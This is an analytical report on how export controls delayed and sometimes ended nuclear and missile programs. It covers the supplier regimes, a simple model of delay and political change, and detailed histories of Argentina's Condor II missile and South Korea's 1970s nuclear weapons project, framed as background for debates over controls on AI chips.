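# When delay from technology controls became lasting abandonment: missile and nuclear programs that ended, and the question for AI

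## How controls on suppliers delay weapons programs, and how delay can end one

Supplier controls are limits that states place on selling or transferring sensitive technology they can make. They include export licensing, cancelled sales and intercepted shipments. Governments have used them to slow the spread of nuclear weapons since the 1970s, and of missiles that could carry those weapons since the 1980s. Argentina's Condor II missile, the nuclear efforts of South Korea and Taiwan, Libya's weapons programs and South Africa's ballistic missiles all ended under some mixture of controls and politics. But Pakistan, India and North Korea built nuclear weapons despite controls, and Iran's nuclear program survived decades of them. The United States and some of its allies now restrict exports of the advanced chips that companies use to develop the most capable AI models, and the older cases bear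 on whether the resulting delay could ever lead anyone to give up developing such models.

Controls have rarely made a weapon impossible to build. With the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the US Congress tried to cut off other countries' access to nuclear technology almost completely. *Proliferation Control Regimes*, a 2012 Congressional Research Service background report, says it was clear by the 1950s that this had stopped neither the Soviet Union nor the United Kingdom, and Congress revised the Act in 1954 to seek influence through cooperation. The report describes delay as a possible "next best option" where outsiders cannot quickly change a government's reasons for wanting the weapon.

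### What a newcomer has to make or buy

The hardest part of a first nuclear weapon is the material at its core, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

Making a bomb from uranium requires enrichment, which raises the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, and weapon designers usually want around 90%. Engineers convert the uranium into a gas and feed it into centrifuges, tall cylinders with rotors that spin very fast. The heavier uranium-238 drifts toward the wall, leaving the gas near the centre slightly richer in uranium-235. Each centrifuge does very little enrichment, so a plant passes the gas through hundreds or thousands of them. The rotors must be made from strong, light materials and machined precisely, and newcomers have typically bought some or all of the materials, the machine tools and the design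 abroad.

In a reactor, some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Operators take the used fuel out, let it cool, chop it up, dissolve it in acid and separate the plutonium chemically, a step called reprocessing. The chemistry is old and well documented, but the work is difficult because the radiation forces workers to handle everything remotely, behind heavy shielding. Newcomers to this route usually imported the reactor, sometimes the heavy water that lets a reactor run on natural uranium, and, if a supplier would sell one, the reprocessing plant.

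Three parts of a ballistic missile matter here. The motor burns solid or liquid propellant for the first minutes of flight and provides all the thrust. The guidance set measures the missile's acceleration and rotation with accelerometers and gyroscopes, steers while the motor burns, and on many designs cuts the thrust at the right speed. The missile then coasts, and a small error at cut-off becomes a large miss. The re-entry vehicle is the shell that protects the warhead from heat as it falls back through the atmosphere. Heating rises steeply with range, so a builder who has mastered short-range rockets still has a new materials problem to solve before building long-range ones.

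Almost no newcomer to missile building made everything it needed at home. The five programs that most worried Washington around 1980, those of Israel, Libya, South Korea, Taiwan and India, all depended on a small number of mainly industrialized countries for components, know-how and manufacturing technology (Bowen 1997, *U.S. Policy on Ballistic Missile Proliferation*). Programs commonly lacked guidance instruments, which few firms could make accurately enough, and equipment for casting large solid motors. Argentina's Condor II also relied on numerous West European firms. Much of what these programs needed had civilian uses too, and the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency warned in its 1980 annual report that a buyer could assemble missile technology piece by piece through ordinary commercial licences.

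### The two supplier groups

India's first nuclear test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied and that ran on American heavy water. The following year, seven supplier governments began meeting in London. Their meetings became the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which now has 48 participating governments. *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (Reitmann, 2025) describes its two control lists. The first covers goods made specially for nuclear use, such as reactor parts and centrifuges. Buyers of these goods must promise not to use them for explosives, and a state without nuclear weapons must accept international inspection of all its nuclear activities. Enrichment and reprocessing equipment carries further conditions. The second list covers dual-use goods, including certain valves, pumps, lasers and radiation shielding windows.

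The Nuclear Suppliers Group has had a dual-use list only since 1992. It created the list because earlier controls had failed to stop Iraq, a party to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, from buying unlisted dual-use items and using them to build equipment that the suppliers did control. By its own account, the group did not meet regularly between 1978 and 1991. Its rules therefore covered less in most of the Cold War cases than they do today, and pressure from a single government, usually the United States, often mattered more than the common guidelines.

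Controls on missile technology came later. President Reagan ordered a policy on nuclear-capable missiles in November 1982, and the United States negotiated common rules with the other six G7 countries until April 1987, when the seven announced the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR). Bowen reports that the United States took about 18 months to persuade its partners to cover civilian space launchers as well. Launchers and missiles use virtually identical technology, so exempting launchers would have left almost no one covered by the rules.

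The regime's central threshold is a payload of 500 kg carried 300 km. *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (Spector, 2018) quotes Richard Speier, one of the American negotiators, as explaining that 500 kg is roughly the mass of an unsophisticated nuclear weapon, and 300 km is the strategic distance in the most compact regions where its use seemed likely. Category I covers complete rockets and drones that reach the threshold, and major subsystems such as rocket stages, guidance sets and engines. The MTCR guidelines set a "strong presumption to deny" exports of these items, often shortened to a presumption of denial. Governments may make exceptions only on rare occasions and with binding assurances from the buyer's government. The guidelines rule out any transfer of production facilities for Category I items. Category II covers less sensitive, mostly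 dual-use goods, whose export governments judge case by case.

Neither group is a treaty organisation or makes licensing decisions. Each government decides for itself, so the strength of a control depends on the least careful government that can supply the item. When the Condor II's suppliers came to light in the winter of 1987–88, many of them were firms in countries that had just joined the MTCR. Help had also come from Sweden and Switzerland, which were not members. Governments can also relax the presumption of denial. In January 2025, President Biden allowed wider exports of Category I missiles and space-launch technology to certain partners (Flatoff, 2025, *Biden Loosens Missile Technology Export Controls*). That September, the State Department announced that it would review drone exports much as it reviews sales of manned fighter aircraft. *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track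 Drone Sales* (Kuramitsu, 2025) describes this change as a unilateral reinterpretation of the regime's rules.

### How a refused sale becomes lost years

Controls delay a program most simply by taking away a supplier. Engineers who have planned a plant around one firm's equipment must find another seller or change the plan, and a later cancellation spoils more finished work. The NSG tries to prevent them from finding another seller. A government that refuses a dual-use sale notifies the other members, and they consult it before approving the same sale to the same buyer. Without this step, Reitmann points out, a buyer could "shop around". He also reports that rising geopolitical tension has reduced what members share, so the system may now delay buyers less than it once did.

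A program that cannot find a seller can use a worse substitute. Iraq's workaround of building a machine from unlisted parts is an example, and it takes longer than buying the machine. A worse part also causes problems after it is finished. A crude gyroscope makes a missile less accurate, and a plant with weak centrifuges needs more of them.

The other way to get around a supplier's refusal is smuggling, which involves front companies, false destinations, middlemen's prices and small lots of doubtful quality. Spector describes how Iranian and North Korean buyers routed missile goods through transit states, and how the United States built a network of governments willing to stop suspect cargo on the way. But smuggling does not always slow a program. The black-market network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold centrifuge technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea, and a buyer that gets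 working designs and parts from a single source may save years of development if its own engineers can use them.

Controls can also expose a program, which can matter even if it does not delay the work. A refused licence or a seized container gives foreign governments evidence of what a state is building, often well before a test would. That evidence gives outsiders an occasion to use leverage, meaning harm they can credibly threaten or benefits they can offer to a government deciding about its program. Ozga (1994), in *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime*, lists letting developers know that others have noticed them as one of the regime's uses.

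It is hard to establish how many years a given refusal delayed a program, because nobody can observe the same program with and without it. Ozga credits the MTCR with schedule delays, higher costs, scarce parts and some cancellations, but concludes that it "buys time" and cannot stop a state without other pressures. That seems the right starting assumption. Technology also spreads over time. The Congressional Research Service noted in 2012 that much of the most significant weapons technology was already 50 years old, so the same refusal will tend to buy less time with each decade.

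### Delay, denial and abandonment

The literature on controls often conflates delay, denial and abandonment, but the cases are hard to understand unless the three are kept distinct. Delay is the extra time a program needs because of controls, while its government still wants the weapon. Denial means the state never obtains the capability it sought. Abandonment is a government's decision to end a program, followed by years in which nobody resumes it; the nuclear literature also calls this rollback.

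Denial and abandonment can occur separately. Iraq was denied missiles after the 1991 Gulf War, when the UN Security Council ordered the elimination of its missile arsenal and its government had little choice. Bulgaria, Hungary and other Eastern European states abandoned Category I missiles that they already owned, scrapping them in the 1990s and early 2000s.

In this report, a program counts as abandoned only if it stays ended for at least ten years. This threshold is a convention, chosen to exclude pauses caused by lack of money and promises that a government makes under pressure and quietly breaks. In most countries, ten years is also long enough for a new government to take office and reconsider the decision. A state can meet this test while keeping its trained engineers and laboratories, so it may still be able to build the weapon.

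Spector lists missile programs that ended or shrank after 1987, including the Condor II, two Brazilian missiles, and launcher or missile projects in Taiwan and South Africa. He writes that virtually all of the diplomatic efforts to curb these programs had help from outside events: new leaders, an easier security situation, the collapse of the Soviet Union, or a wish to join the Western economy. He credits the MTCR with letting diplomats "exploit openings created by external events". If he is right, a control should be judged by whether it kept a program unfinished until such an opening came. Some scholars doubt that technology is still a barrier for anyone, a dispute best taken up after the cases.

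### A waiting-time model

The simple arithmetic model below illustrates why delay matters. It is this reference's own and is not an estimate from the cases.

Suppose that a program needs T more years to finish, and that a political shift that would end it (a new leader, a new alliance, a debt crisis) arrives at a constant rate of h per year. For small values h is close to the chance in any single year. The chance that no such shift comes in T years is e^(−hT), so the chance that one comes before the program is complete is

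1 − e^(−hT)

Take a program that is five years from completion, and controls that add another five.

| Rate of ending shifts (h) | Chance of an ending in 5 years | Chance in 10 years | Gain from the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 5% | 10% | 4.6 points |
| 0.1 | 39% | 63% | 23.9 points |
| 0.5 | 92% | 99% | 7.5 points |

The gain from the same five-year delay is about five times as large at h = 0.1 as at h = 0.01. A government with a settled reason to want the bomb, and no rival likely to replace it, will usually wait out the delay. A program with very weak political support would probably have collapsed without any controls. Delay helps most between these extremes, and with these values of T the gain peaks at about h = 0.14, where a shift that ends the program comes about every seven years on average.

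The least realistic assumption is that h is constant. Political openings come in clusters, as they did around the end of the Cold War, so a five-year delay from 1985 to 1990 is far more likely to end a program than one that finishes just before those openings. An analyst looking back can also choose h to fit the result, because a program that ended seems in hindsight to have always been fragile.

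Controls can also change h, which matters as much as delay because the formula depends only on the product of h and T. If exposure and outside pressure double h from 0.1 to 0.2, the chance of an ending within five years rises to 63% with no delay at all. But controls can also lower h. India was a prominent critic of the MTCR in the early 1990s, calling it discriminatory, as Ozga reports. It joined in 2016. A government that can present foreign refusals as an insult may find its program easier to defend at home, and engineers who learn to make the missing parts themselves become another group that wants the program to continue. If controls add five years but halve h to 0.05, the chance of an ending is 39%, the same as without controls.

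T is also uncertain, often even to the program's own managers, and it depends on politics, because a government that is losing interest spends less and finishes later. Countries can also give up weapons that are already complete. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet nuclear weapons left on their territory, although under the model it would have been too late for that to happen.

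## Argentina's Condor II missile and its partners in Egypt and Iraq

The Condor II was a two-stage ballistic missile that the Argentine Air Force developed in the 1980s, with Egypt and Iraq as partners and West European firms as its main suppliers. It was designed to carry about 500 kg over 750 to 1,000 km, more than twice the range at which the MTCR's strictest rules begin. No complete missile ever flew. Egypt left the program in 1989. Argentina cancelled it in 1991 and gave up most of the hardware in 1993. Iraq kept building its own version until the Gulf War of 1991. Because all three governments wanted the same missile from the same suppliers, the case is a rare chance to compare how governments reacted to the same controls.

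### The missile and the money behind it

The Air Force started with a smaller rocket, the single-stage Condor I, which had a planned range of 150 km. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Overview*, the Falklands War of 1982 made the Air Force more ambitious. France stopped arms sales when the war began, leaving Argentina with only five Exocet anti-ship missiles for the whole conflict, and the Air Force struggled to fight far out over the sea. Its officers then wanted a missile that could reach the islands from the mainland. They had also considered a nuclear warhead. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Argentina Missile Chronology* (2010), which draws on press reports, court papers and declassified intelligence, a secret Air Force group studied the idea from 1979 to 1981. The group concluded that the Air Force could not obtain highly enriched uranium or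 plutonium, and the Air Force turned to conventional warheads.

Michael Hardin, a former CIA analyst of missile proliferation, described the missile's design in a talk in 2000. The first stage burned solid propellant. Engineers originally based the second stage on a liquid-fuel engine from Ariane, the European space launcher, then designed a solid-fuel replacement, a change that added cost and time. Valves can't shut down a solid motor as they can a liquid engine, so the builders needed another way to cut the thrust at the right speed. They would have had to prove that method in flight tests, which the program never reached.

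In October 1984 an Egyptian delegation representing Iraq signed an agreement in Buenos Aires for a $3.2 billion project. Iraq was to pay just over three-quarters of the cost. Egypt acted as go-between because its good relations with Washington made its purchases less suspicious. Argentina contributed the solid-fuel work, the test sites and its European contacts. Egypt and Iraq, which called the missile the Badr-2000, were each to receive 200 missiles and the factories to make more. Argentine officials spent years denying the Iraqi connection. José Horacio Juanarena, a former defence minister, insisted as late as September 1990 that Iraq had never taken part in any way.

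Argentina had an elected government by the time of the 1984 agreement. President Raúl Alfonsín could have stopped the project, but in April 1985 he signed a secret decree approving the delivery of 44 rocket motors and four test motors to Egypt. His government saw the program as a way to attract foreign money and European technology. It may also have needed the Air Force's goodwill. During an army rebellion in January 1988, Air Force planes flew over the rebels' positions in support of the government, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative suggests the Air Force may have done this in return for Alfonsín's backing of the missile.

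### The Consen group

The technology came through a group of companies centred on Consen, a firm in Zug, Switzerland. Consen had affiliates in Argentina, Austria, West Germany, Monaco, Britain and New Jersey, and drew many of its missile experts from Messerschmitt-Bölkow-Blohm (MBB), a large West German aerospace company. When American officials warned MBB about its involvement, the company reportedly put more than 30 senior managers and engineers on leave to set up a separate firm for the project. Consen was nominally independent but used MBB's offices.

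An internal Consen document from June 1987 shows how the group divided the work. MBB was to supply guidance systems and general missile knowledge, and Sagem of France was to supply the inertial navigation equipment. SNIA-BPD, an Italian subsidiary of Fiat, would provide the motors and solid fuel, and MAN of West Germany would build the mobile launchers. About twenty West European firms and more than 150 engineers contributed. A German manager ran the main Argentine plant at Falda del Carmen, near the city of Córdoba, until 1990.

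This arrangement gave Argentina expertise that would have taken it many years to develop, but it also made the project fragile. In April 1990 the US Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) judged that the solid-fuel missile projects in all three countries were "highly dependent" on Western technology from the Consen group, and that the Consen companies needed these customers to stay in business. If governments frightened off the suppliers, Consen could not deliver and its customers had little reason to pay.

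### What the controls did

Pressure on the Condor II's suppliers began before the MTCR existed. In 1984 Britain, which expected the missile to threaten the Falklands, started pressing West Germany to end its cooperation. In June 1985 an MBB director told the Argentine general in charge of development that political pressure prevented the company from continuing, but offered to send a group of MBB experts to work in the client country instead. MBB later said in one statement that it had withdrawn in 1985 and in another that it had withdrawn in 1986, but admitted carrying out a feasibility study for the missile as late as 1987. The early pressure seems to have shifted the work elsewhere more than it stopped it.

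The controls tightened in 1988. Italian officials found four stabiliser fins for the missile, and the Italian government ordered the fins destroyed at Washington's request. Production of the fins in Italy stalled, and by the end of the year the program's managers had decided to make them at Falda del Carmen. In September the MTCR members held their first plenary meeting, in Rome, and named the Condor II as a project to block. In October American officials stopped a sale of propellant mixers to Iraq. Five years earlier, an Italian firm had legally sold Argentina three American-made mixers for the same purpose.

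A US criminal case probably did the project the most damage. In 1988 US authorities charged Abdelkader Helmy, an Egyptian-born scientist living in California, with conspiring to export missile materials for it. He later pleaded guilty to illegally exporting 436 pounds of a carbon composite fabric that protects rocket nozzles from heat. The Congressional Record includes a September 1989 letter to the prosecutor from the Defense Intelligence Agency, which had known of Helmy's activities since June 1986. The agency found his shopping list entirely consistent with building a ballistic missile and judged that completion of the missile was "doubtful" without his group's purchases. The agency had a reason to stress the harm because it was writing for a prosecution, but the historian Owen Sirrs also concluded that the indictment essentially broke up the network.

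German customs officers raided MBB's offices in April 1989. Consen filed for bankruptcy in Switzerland on 30 June, and at the end of July Italian police detained nine former SNIA technicians and searched the company's premises. An Italian court cleared the nine men in 1992 because Italy had passed its law on arms and military technology exports only after the transfers took place. By then, Consen's affiliates were already closing because of the publicity from the investigations.

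Consen also faced pressure unrelated to export controls. In May 1988 a bomb destroyed the car of one of its directors, Ekkehard Schrotz. Some accounts blamed Israeli intelligence, although an obscure pro-Iranian group claimed the attack. Later that year another bomb exploded in front of a truck due to take German and Italian technicians to the missile plant in Egypt. By late 1990 the former MBB specialists had retired, and a British newspaper attributed their departure to bad publicity, government pressure and threats to their safety. No one can tell how many would have left because of the legal risk alone.

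The program also never had a working guidance system. In the last months of 1988, engineers could not program the interface between the guidance equipment and the missile's steering controls, and the project stalled. In September 1989 the head of the Air Force, José Juliá, told officials in Washington that Argentina had built a motor and an airframe but had no guidance system, and that lack of money had halted guidance work for several months. Technology controls cannot explain all of these problems. French firms had delivered some guidance equipment, which American officials were still trying to find in 1992, so part of the difficulty was making purchased parts work together.

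According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's summary, the CIA's partly declassified *Iraqi Ballistic Missile Developments* (1990) reported that the program had virtually halted in Argentina and Egypt by July 1989 because of international pressure, the MTCR and technical difficulties. The CIA did not rank the three causes. The date is more useful, because Carlos Menem became president of Argentina that same month.

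### Debt, Menem and the Gulf War

Menem took office on 8 July 1989, five months early, after hyperinflation and food riots had led Alfonsín to resign. Estimates of monthly inflation that year range from 40% to 150%. Argentina had a foreign debt of more than $60 billion and was $2 billion to $4 billion behind on payments. It was also losing its missile partners. In 1988 Egypt had threatened to cut its funding because Consen was behind schedule, and it left the project in September 1989. Iraq also withdrew its funding from the Argentine program that year. The political scientist Dinshaw Mistry estimates that Argentina would have needed at least $6.6 billion to continue alone, about a tenth of its foreign debt.

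Even so, Menem did not cancel the missile at once. As president-elect he had spoken in favour of continuing it, but shortly before taking office he told a newspaper that Argentina lacked the international standing to sustain such a project. In September 1989 President George H. W. Bush asked him to suspend the work, and a Pentagon official told Juliá that Argentina would get no American credits or assistance unless it ended the program. Menem announced in Washington that he would continue it for peaceful purposes. In December, US military officials reported that he had ordered the work to stop in October, but that they had seen many signs of activity since.

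The United States was now using leverage it had previously held back. In September 1988, while Argentina was renegotiating its debts, the Reagan administration had apparently been reluctant to raise the missile at all. Under Bush, American officials tied the missile to credits, space cooperation and eventually technology sales. Domingo Cavallo, Menem's foreign minister and later his economy minister, became the main advocate of accepting these terms. He concluded that Argentina could have neither good relations with Washington nor World Bank help with its debt while the Condor II survived.

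In a 1997 book, Cavallo gave another reason for Menem's decision. He wrote that at a meeting in Belgrade in September 1989, Libya's leader, Muammar Gaddafi, claimed to have supported Menem's election campaign in exchange for talks on buying the missile. According to Cavallo, Menem left more determined to end the program quickly. The story may be true, but Cavallo had fallen out with the government before publishing it, and he had an interest in presenting himself as a witness to corruption.

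Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in August 1990 greatly strengthened Cavallo's case. Argentina sent two navy ships to join the coalition against Iraq, which made its earlier help with Iraq's missiles very awkward. In September, Cavallo told Congress that Iraq had taken part in the Condor II, so the missile's defenders had to explain the partnership as well as the cost. As proof of Iraq's role, he showed an opposition deputy a secret decree that Alfonsín had signed in 1987.

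### From the freeze to MTCR membership

The government ended the program in stages over more than three years. On 21 April 1990 Defence Minister Humberto Romero announced that the government had frozen the project "because of a political decision and lack of funds". American officials had heard similar assurances before. When Juliá told a State Department official in May that the project had died, the official replied, "Yes, the project has died many times, but still it continues dying."

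On 20 July Menem signed Secret Decree 1373. It dissolved INTESA, the state-backed company that Alfonsín had approved for the project, and cancelled its contracts to develop and export missile technology. It also transferred control of Falda del Carmen from the Air Force to the head of the joint general staff. In October Menem told Bush that the program was "completely deactivated". A dozen American officials toured the sites in January 1991 and were not convinced. That spring Cavallo and Defence Minister Erman González argued for 43 days over what to do with the missile and its factory. Ernesto Crespo, the retired Air Force commander who had done most to build the Condor II, warned that Argentina would become a "banana republic" if it gave up the missile. Menem had the Air Force punish him, and Juliá placed him under house arrest for 30 days.

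Decree 995/91 ended the dispute. It dissolved the Air Force's space commission and transferred the missile's staff, installations and materials to a new civilian agency, the National Space Activities Commission (CONAE). Article 8 ordered officials to dismantle, convert or put out of use every Condor II component, to achieve the "complete and irreversible cancellation" of the project. Menem signed the decree on 28 May 1991 and the gazette published it on 3 June, according to the official text, the Boletín Oficial's *Decreto Nacional Nº 995/91* (1991). The Boletín Oficial's *Decreto 716/2022* (2022) also gives 28 May. The Nuclear Threat Initiative gives that date in one entry but 28 August in another, possibly through confusion with Argentina's announcement on 28 August that it would follow the MTCR guidelines.

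In August 1992, Milhollin and White predicted in *Missiles too Dangerous to Name* that, despite the decree, Menem would merely move the missile to the space program, where a future president could turn it back into a weapon. Their worry was reasonable at the time, because the Air Force had obstructed an inventory and 14 first stages were still in storage at Falda del Carmen. But later governments did not revive the missile, and CONAE's subsequent rocket, the Tronador, began as a civilian launcher project. The Condor II therefore easily passes the ten-year test for abandonment.

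The decree covered Argentina's own missile but not its exports. A later decree, 603/92 of April 1992, set up national controls on sensitive exports, and the MTCR's members told Argentina in July that they approved. In January 1993, a ship reached Rota, Spain, with Condor II parts on their way to the United States to be destroyed. It carried 14 motors and, depending on the account, 17 or 30 airframes.

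The United States soon rewarded Argentina. In February 1993 the two governments signed a memorandum that let Argentina buy American computers, nuclear technology and aircraft guidance systems, with the computers being advanced models. In March Washington backed Argentina's application to join the MTCR. But the January shipment had been incomplete. *Argentina Abolishes Missile Program With Iraq*, in the Los Angeles Times, cites sources who said hard-line Air Force officers had kept back two electronic guidance systems, three computers and some launching equipment. The Argentine government recovered these and shipped them to Spain that September, more than two years after the decree. Argentina joined the MTCR in November 1993.

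### Why Egypt and Iraq ended differently

Argentina, Egypt and Iraq all lost the same supplier network in 1988 and 1989, but only Argentina clearly chose to give up the missile.

| | Argentina | Egypt | Iraq |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main role | Host, solid fuel, testing | Go-between and buyer | Main funder and buyer |
| Response to the loss of suppliers | Stalled, then froze the work | Left in September 1989 | Continued at its own plants |
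| What finally stopped the work | Government decision, under US pressure | Scandal, cost and US pressure | War and UN inspection |
| Outcome | Abandonment | Left the partnership; later intentions uncertain | Denial |

The United States had pressed President Hosni Mubarak of Egypt over missiles since late 1987. The Helmy case then implicated his defence minister, Abdel Halim Abu Ghazala, whom Mubarak removed in April 1989. With Consen failing and costs rising, Egypt had little left to gain from the partnership, but it may still have wanted the missile. In 2001 unnamed American and European intelligence sources told a regional news service that Egypt was still developing a 900 km version of the Badr-2000, with German components that arrived through North Korea. This evidence is weak, but it raises enough doubt that Egypt's exit cannot safely be called an abandonment.

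Iraq began building its own Condor II plants in 1987 and contracted with a Consen-linked company for the designs that July. From February 1988, loans from the Atlanta branch of an Italian bank financed between $600 million and $1 billion of Iraqi orders for machine tools and other equipment, some of it for the missile. In June 1990, the CIA expected Iraq to begin production by the early 1990s if foreign help continued, and thought that cutting off that help could delay production until the middle or late 1990s. It still thought Iraq's missile projects would be "difficult, if not impossible, to stop." It expected Iraq to produce the Condor II before Argentina or Egypt, and worried that those two countries might continue their own work through Iraq.

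This estimate is the best evidence of what the controls could do to a government that still wanted the missile. Analysts who studied Iraq's foreign purchases closely thought a complete cut-off would delay the program by several years, but they did not expect it to end the program. War broke out within seven months, so the forecast could not be tested. UN inspectors later found three plants in Iraq identical to those at Falda del Carmen, along with two motors whose serial numbers matched Argentine production. Defence Minister Oscar Camilión denied that Argentina had transferred any technology of its own, saying the technology was "fundamentally German".

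The comparison is strong evidence that losing Consen was not enough by itself to end the program anywhere. It does not isolate the effect of politics, because Iraq also had more money than Argentina and had recently fought a war with Iran.

### Controls, money or foreign policy

American officials have tended to credit the controls with stopping the Condor II. Robert Walpole, who had followed the program closely at the State Department, told a Senate committee in 1999 that US efforts and the MTCR had "worked extremely well and put a stop to the program". Hardin called the Condor II the most successful case of missile nonproliferation. Both men were judging a policy their own agencies had worked on, but they were right that the program had stalled badly before Menem ended it.

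The MTCR's own contribution is harder to judge. MBB had begun to withdraw two years before the regime existed, and Helmy's prosecution rested on American export law. Italy joined the regime in 1987 but still lacked the laws to convict the SNIA technicians. The MTCR probably mattered most as a common standard that Washington could cite when it pressed Italy and West Germany, and later as a group that Argentina wanted to join.

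Romero and Menem blamed a lack of money, as did an unnamed senior Air Force officer in 1993. This explanation suited a government that did not want to admit giving in to Washington; in May 1991 Menem denied any American or European pressure. The shortage was real, though, and the controls had made it worse. Egypt threatened to stop paying because Consen was late, partly because its suppliers were under investigation. But a lack of money explains only why a government would freeze a program, not why Argentina shipped finished motors abroad for destruction or spent two years taking guidance equipment back from its own officers.

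Menem's foreign policy explains those steps much better. *Realismo Periférico. Ciencia y tecnología* (Blinder, 2011) examines the influence of Carlos Escudé, an Argentine scholar whose theory of "peripheral realism" matched the government's approach. Escudé argued that a poor, indebted and strategically unimportant country should avoid confronting great powers unless its people's material interests are at stake. He listed cancelling the Condor II among the policy's successes, along with sending forces to the Gulf and restoring relations with Britain. Blinder doubts that the theory could have become policy without the end of the Cold War and the economic crisis of 1989. *Tecnología misilística y sus usos duales* (Blinder, 2011) attributes the missile's end to another state's power to prevent its development. On that account, outside pressure was decisive, but it worked more by influencing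 the government than by hindering the engineers.

The explanations fit together when placed in order. By mid-1989, controls, technical failures and the loss of partners had left Argentina with a missile it could not guide. Menem's government could then give it up in exchange for American goodwill and lose fairly little military capability. If the Condor II had flown successfully in 1988, the Air Force would have had a working weapon to defend, Iraq would have had a better reason to keep paying, and Cavallo would probably have faced a much harder fight. In the waiting-time model's terms, the delay kept the missile unfinished until a government arrived that had more to gain from giving it up.

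Many Argentines thought their country had given up too much. In March 1993 deputies from Alfonsín's party supported joining the MTCR but objected to destroying the solid-fuel equipment, which they wanted to keep for peaceful use under international inspection. In 1997, when Brazil was preparing to launch its own space rocket, Alfonsín called the cancellation a "useless, anti-Argentine, and unnecessary gesture". Andrés Cisneros, the deputy foreign minister, replied that Brazil had its launcher because it had developed it correctly and within the MTCR's rules, while the Condor II had been a clandestine operation. Escudé agreed with the critics that nobody had shown that concessions to great powers bring economic benefits, and claimed only that defying them had reliably harmed Argentina.

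## South Korea's nuclear weapons effort and the cancelled French reprocessing plant

Argentina relied on foreign firms to build the Condor II but, unlike South Korea, did not rely on the United States for its defense. In the early 1970s the United States kept more than 40,000 troops in South Korea to deter another invasion from the North, and American loans paid for much of the country's nuclear power program. President Park Chung-hee, a general who had ruled since the early 1960s, nevertheless started a secret nuclear weapons project and ordered a reprocessing plant from France. His government cancelled the plant in January 1976 and suspended the weapons project that December. Work on missiles and explosives continued until after Park's death, when a new military ruler shut it down.

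### Why Park doubted American protection

In 1970 the Nixon administration decided to withdraw an army division, about 20,000 of the 63,000 American troops in South Korea. The troops left in 1971. According to the State Department's official history, the withdrawal did "limited damage to bilateral goodwill". Park seems to have taken it much harder. *The United States and South Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Program, 1974-1976, Part I* (Burr 2017), a collection of declassified American documents with commentary, cites the historian Se Young Jang's finding that the decision was "a major catalyst" for Park's nuclear effort.

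Park already had reasons to worry. *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* (Hayes and Moon, 2011) describes how North Korean commandos raided the Blue House, the presidential mansion, in January 1968, days before North Korea seized the American ship *Pueblo*. In 1969 North Korea attacked an American spy plane, and the United States prepared to retaliate but did not. Nixon opened relations with China in 1971 without consulting Seoul. The fall of Saigon in April 1975 came too late to start the weapons project, but it may have made Park more determined.

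That June, Park told two American newspaper columnists that South Korea would have to develop its own nuclear capability if the United States removed its nuclear umbrella. Choi and Lee (2024), in *The Falling-Out of Nuclear Suppliers*, use Korean diplomatic archives to argue that Park was using the program as a bargaining chip to get a firmer security guarantee. The interview supports their argument, since a leader who needed secrecy to finish a bomb would probably not have discussed the subject with the *Washington Post*. But he may also have wanted the weapon if the bargaining failed.

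### Project 890

The weapons project, code-named Project 890, belonged to the Agency for Defense Development, a military research body. Most of what outsiders know about it comes from a June 1978 CIA study, released in 2005, that Hayes and Moon examine at length. According to the study, one physicist and an explosives technician had worked on a weapon design since 1972, and Park authorised a full design effort in December 1974. By 1975 the project had separate teams for missiles, nuclear warheads and chemical warheads.

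The nuclear team had about 50 scientists and technicians. The CIA found that it "suffered from internal squabbling and technical incompetence" and had apparently made little progress. The missile team, which had more than 250 people by mid-1976, did better. It was redesigning the Nike Hercules, an American anti-aircraft missile, to hit ground targets up to 350 km away. When the United States opposed the sale of a Lockheed propellant plant in California, the agency bought the manufacturing technology from a French company instead.

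Plutonium was harder to obtain. In January 1972 South Korean officials approached two American companies and a Japanese one about reprocessing technology, but American opposition ended the talks. The South Koreans turned to France that May. In October 1974 the French atomic energy commission signed a memorandum on reprocessing, and in April 1975 Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles (SGN), a French engineering company, signed a contract to build a reprocessing plant. South Korea was also negotiating with Belgium for a small plant to make mixed plutonium-uranium fuel.

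The plant would have needed used fuel, but South Korea had bought its American reactors on terms that barred it from reprocessing their fuel without American consent. It therefore looked to Canada for two types of reactor that run on natural uranium. The CANDU was a large power reactor, and the NRX was a small research reactor of the type that had produced the plutonium for India's 1974 test. *Park Sought to Develop Nuclear Weapons* (Yoon, 2008) reports that the South Korean foreign ministry released a January 1975 letter to Park in which his ambassador in Canada discussed weapons in connection with the reactor talks.

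### What American intelligence knew

In July 1974 the American embassy in Seoul reported a "visceral feeling" that most senior South Korean defence planners wanted the eventual ability to make nuclear weapons. Burr recounts that Richard Lawless, a junior CIA officer at the embassy, then discovered that the Blue House had an office for the secret weapons project. South Korea's attempts to buy sensitive equipment abroad gave American officials further evidence, and in November a French diplomat confirmed the reprocessing talks.

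American estimates of the timetable varied. A report to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger that November said Park had told Korean journalists that he had ordered scientists to build bombs by 1977. The report estimated that South Korea could produce a weapon by 1980 if it violated international safeguards. In January 1975 an interagency study estimated that both weapons and missiles could take up to ten years. The CIA's 1978 study concluded that in late 1974 Park had decided only to acquire the capacity to build bombs, as a precaution.

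The United States had a reason to stop the plant under either reading. In an October 1975 meeting, Deputy Secretary of State Robert Ingersoll told the South Korean ambassador that the plant could produce 20 kg of plutonium in a year of uninterrupted operation, enough for about three bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki. The ambassador, who had just argued that the plant was too small for weapons, admitted that the point was "devastating". Hayes and Moon give a lower figure, about one weapon a year, for the facilities South Korea was exploring.

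### The approaches to Paris and Ottawa

In March 1975 the State Department told its embassy that it aimed to discourage any South Korean effort to develop a nuclear explosive or a means of delivering one. Ambassador Richard Sneider advised against "pussy-footing". But officials first secured the cooperation of the other suppliers, so that South Korea could not replace one supplier with another.

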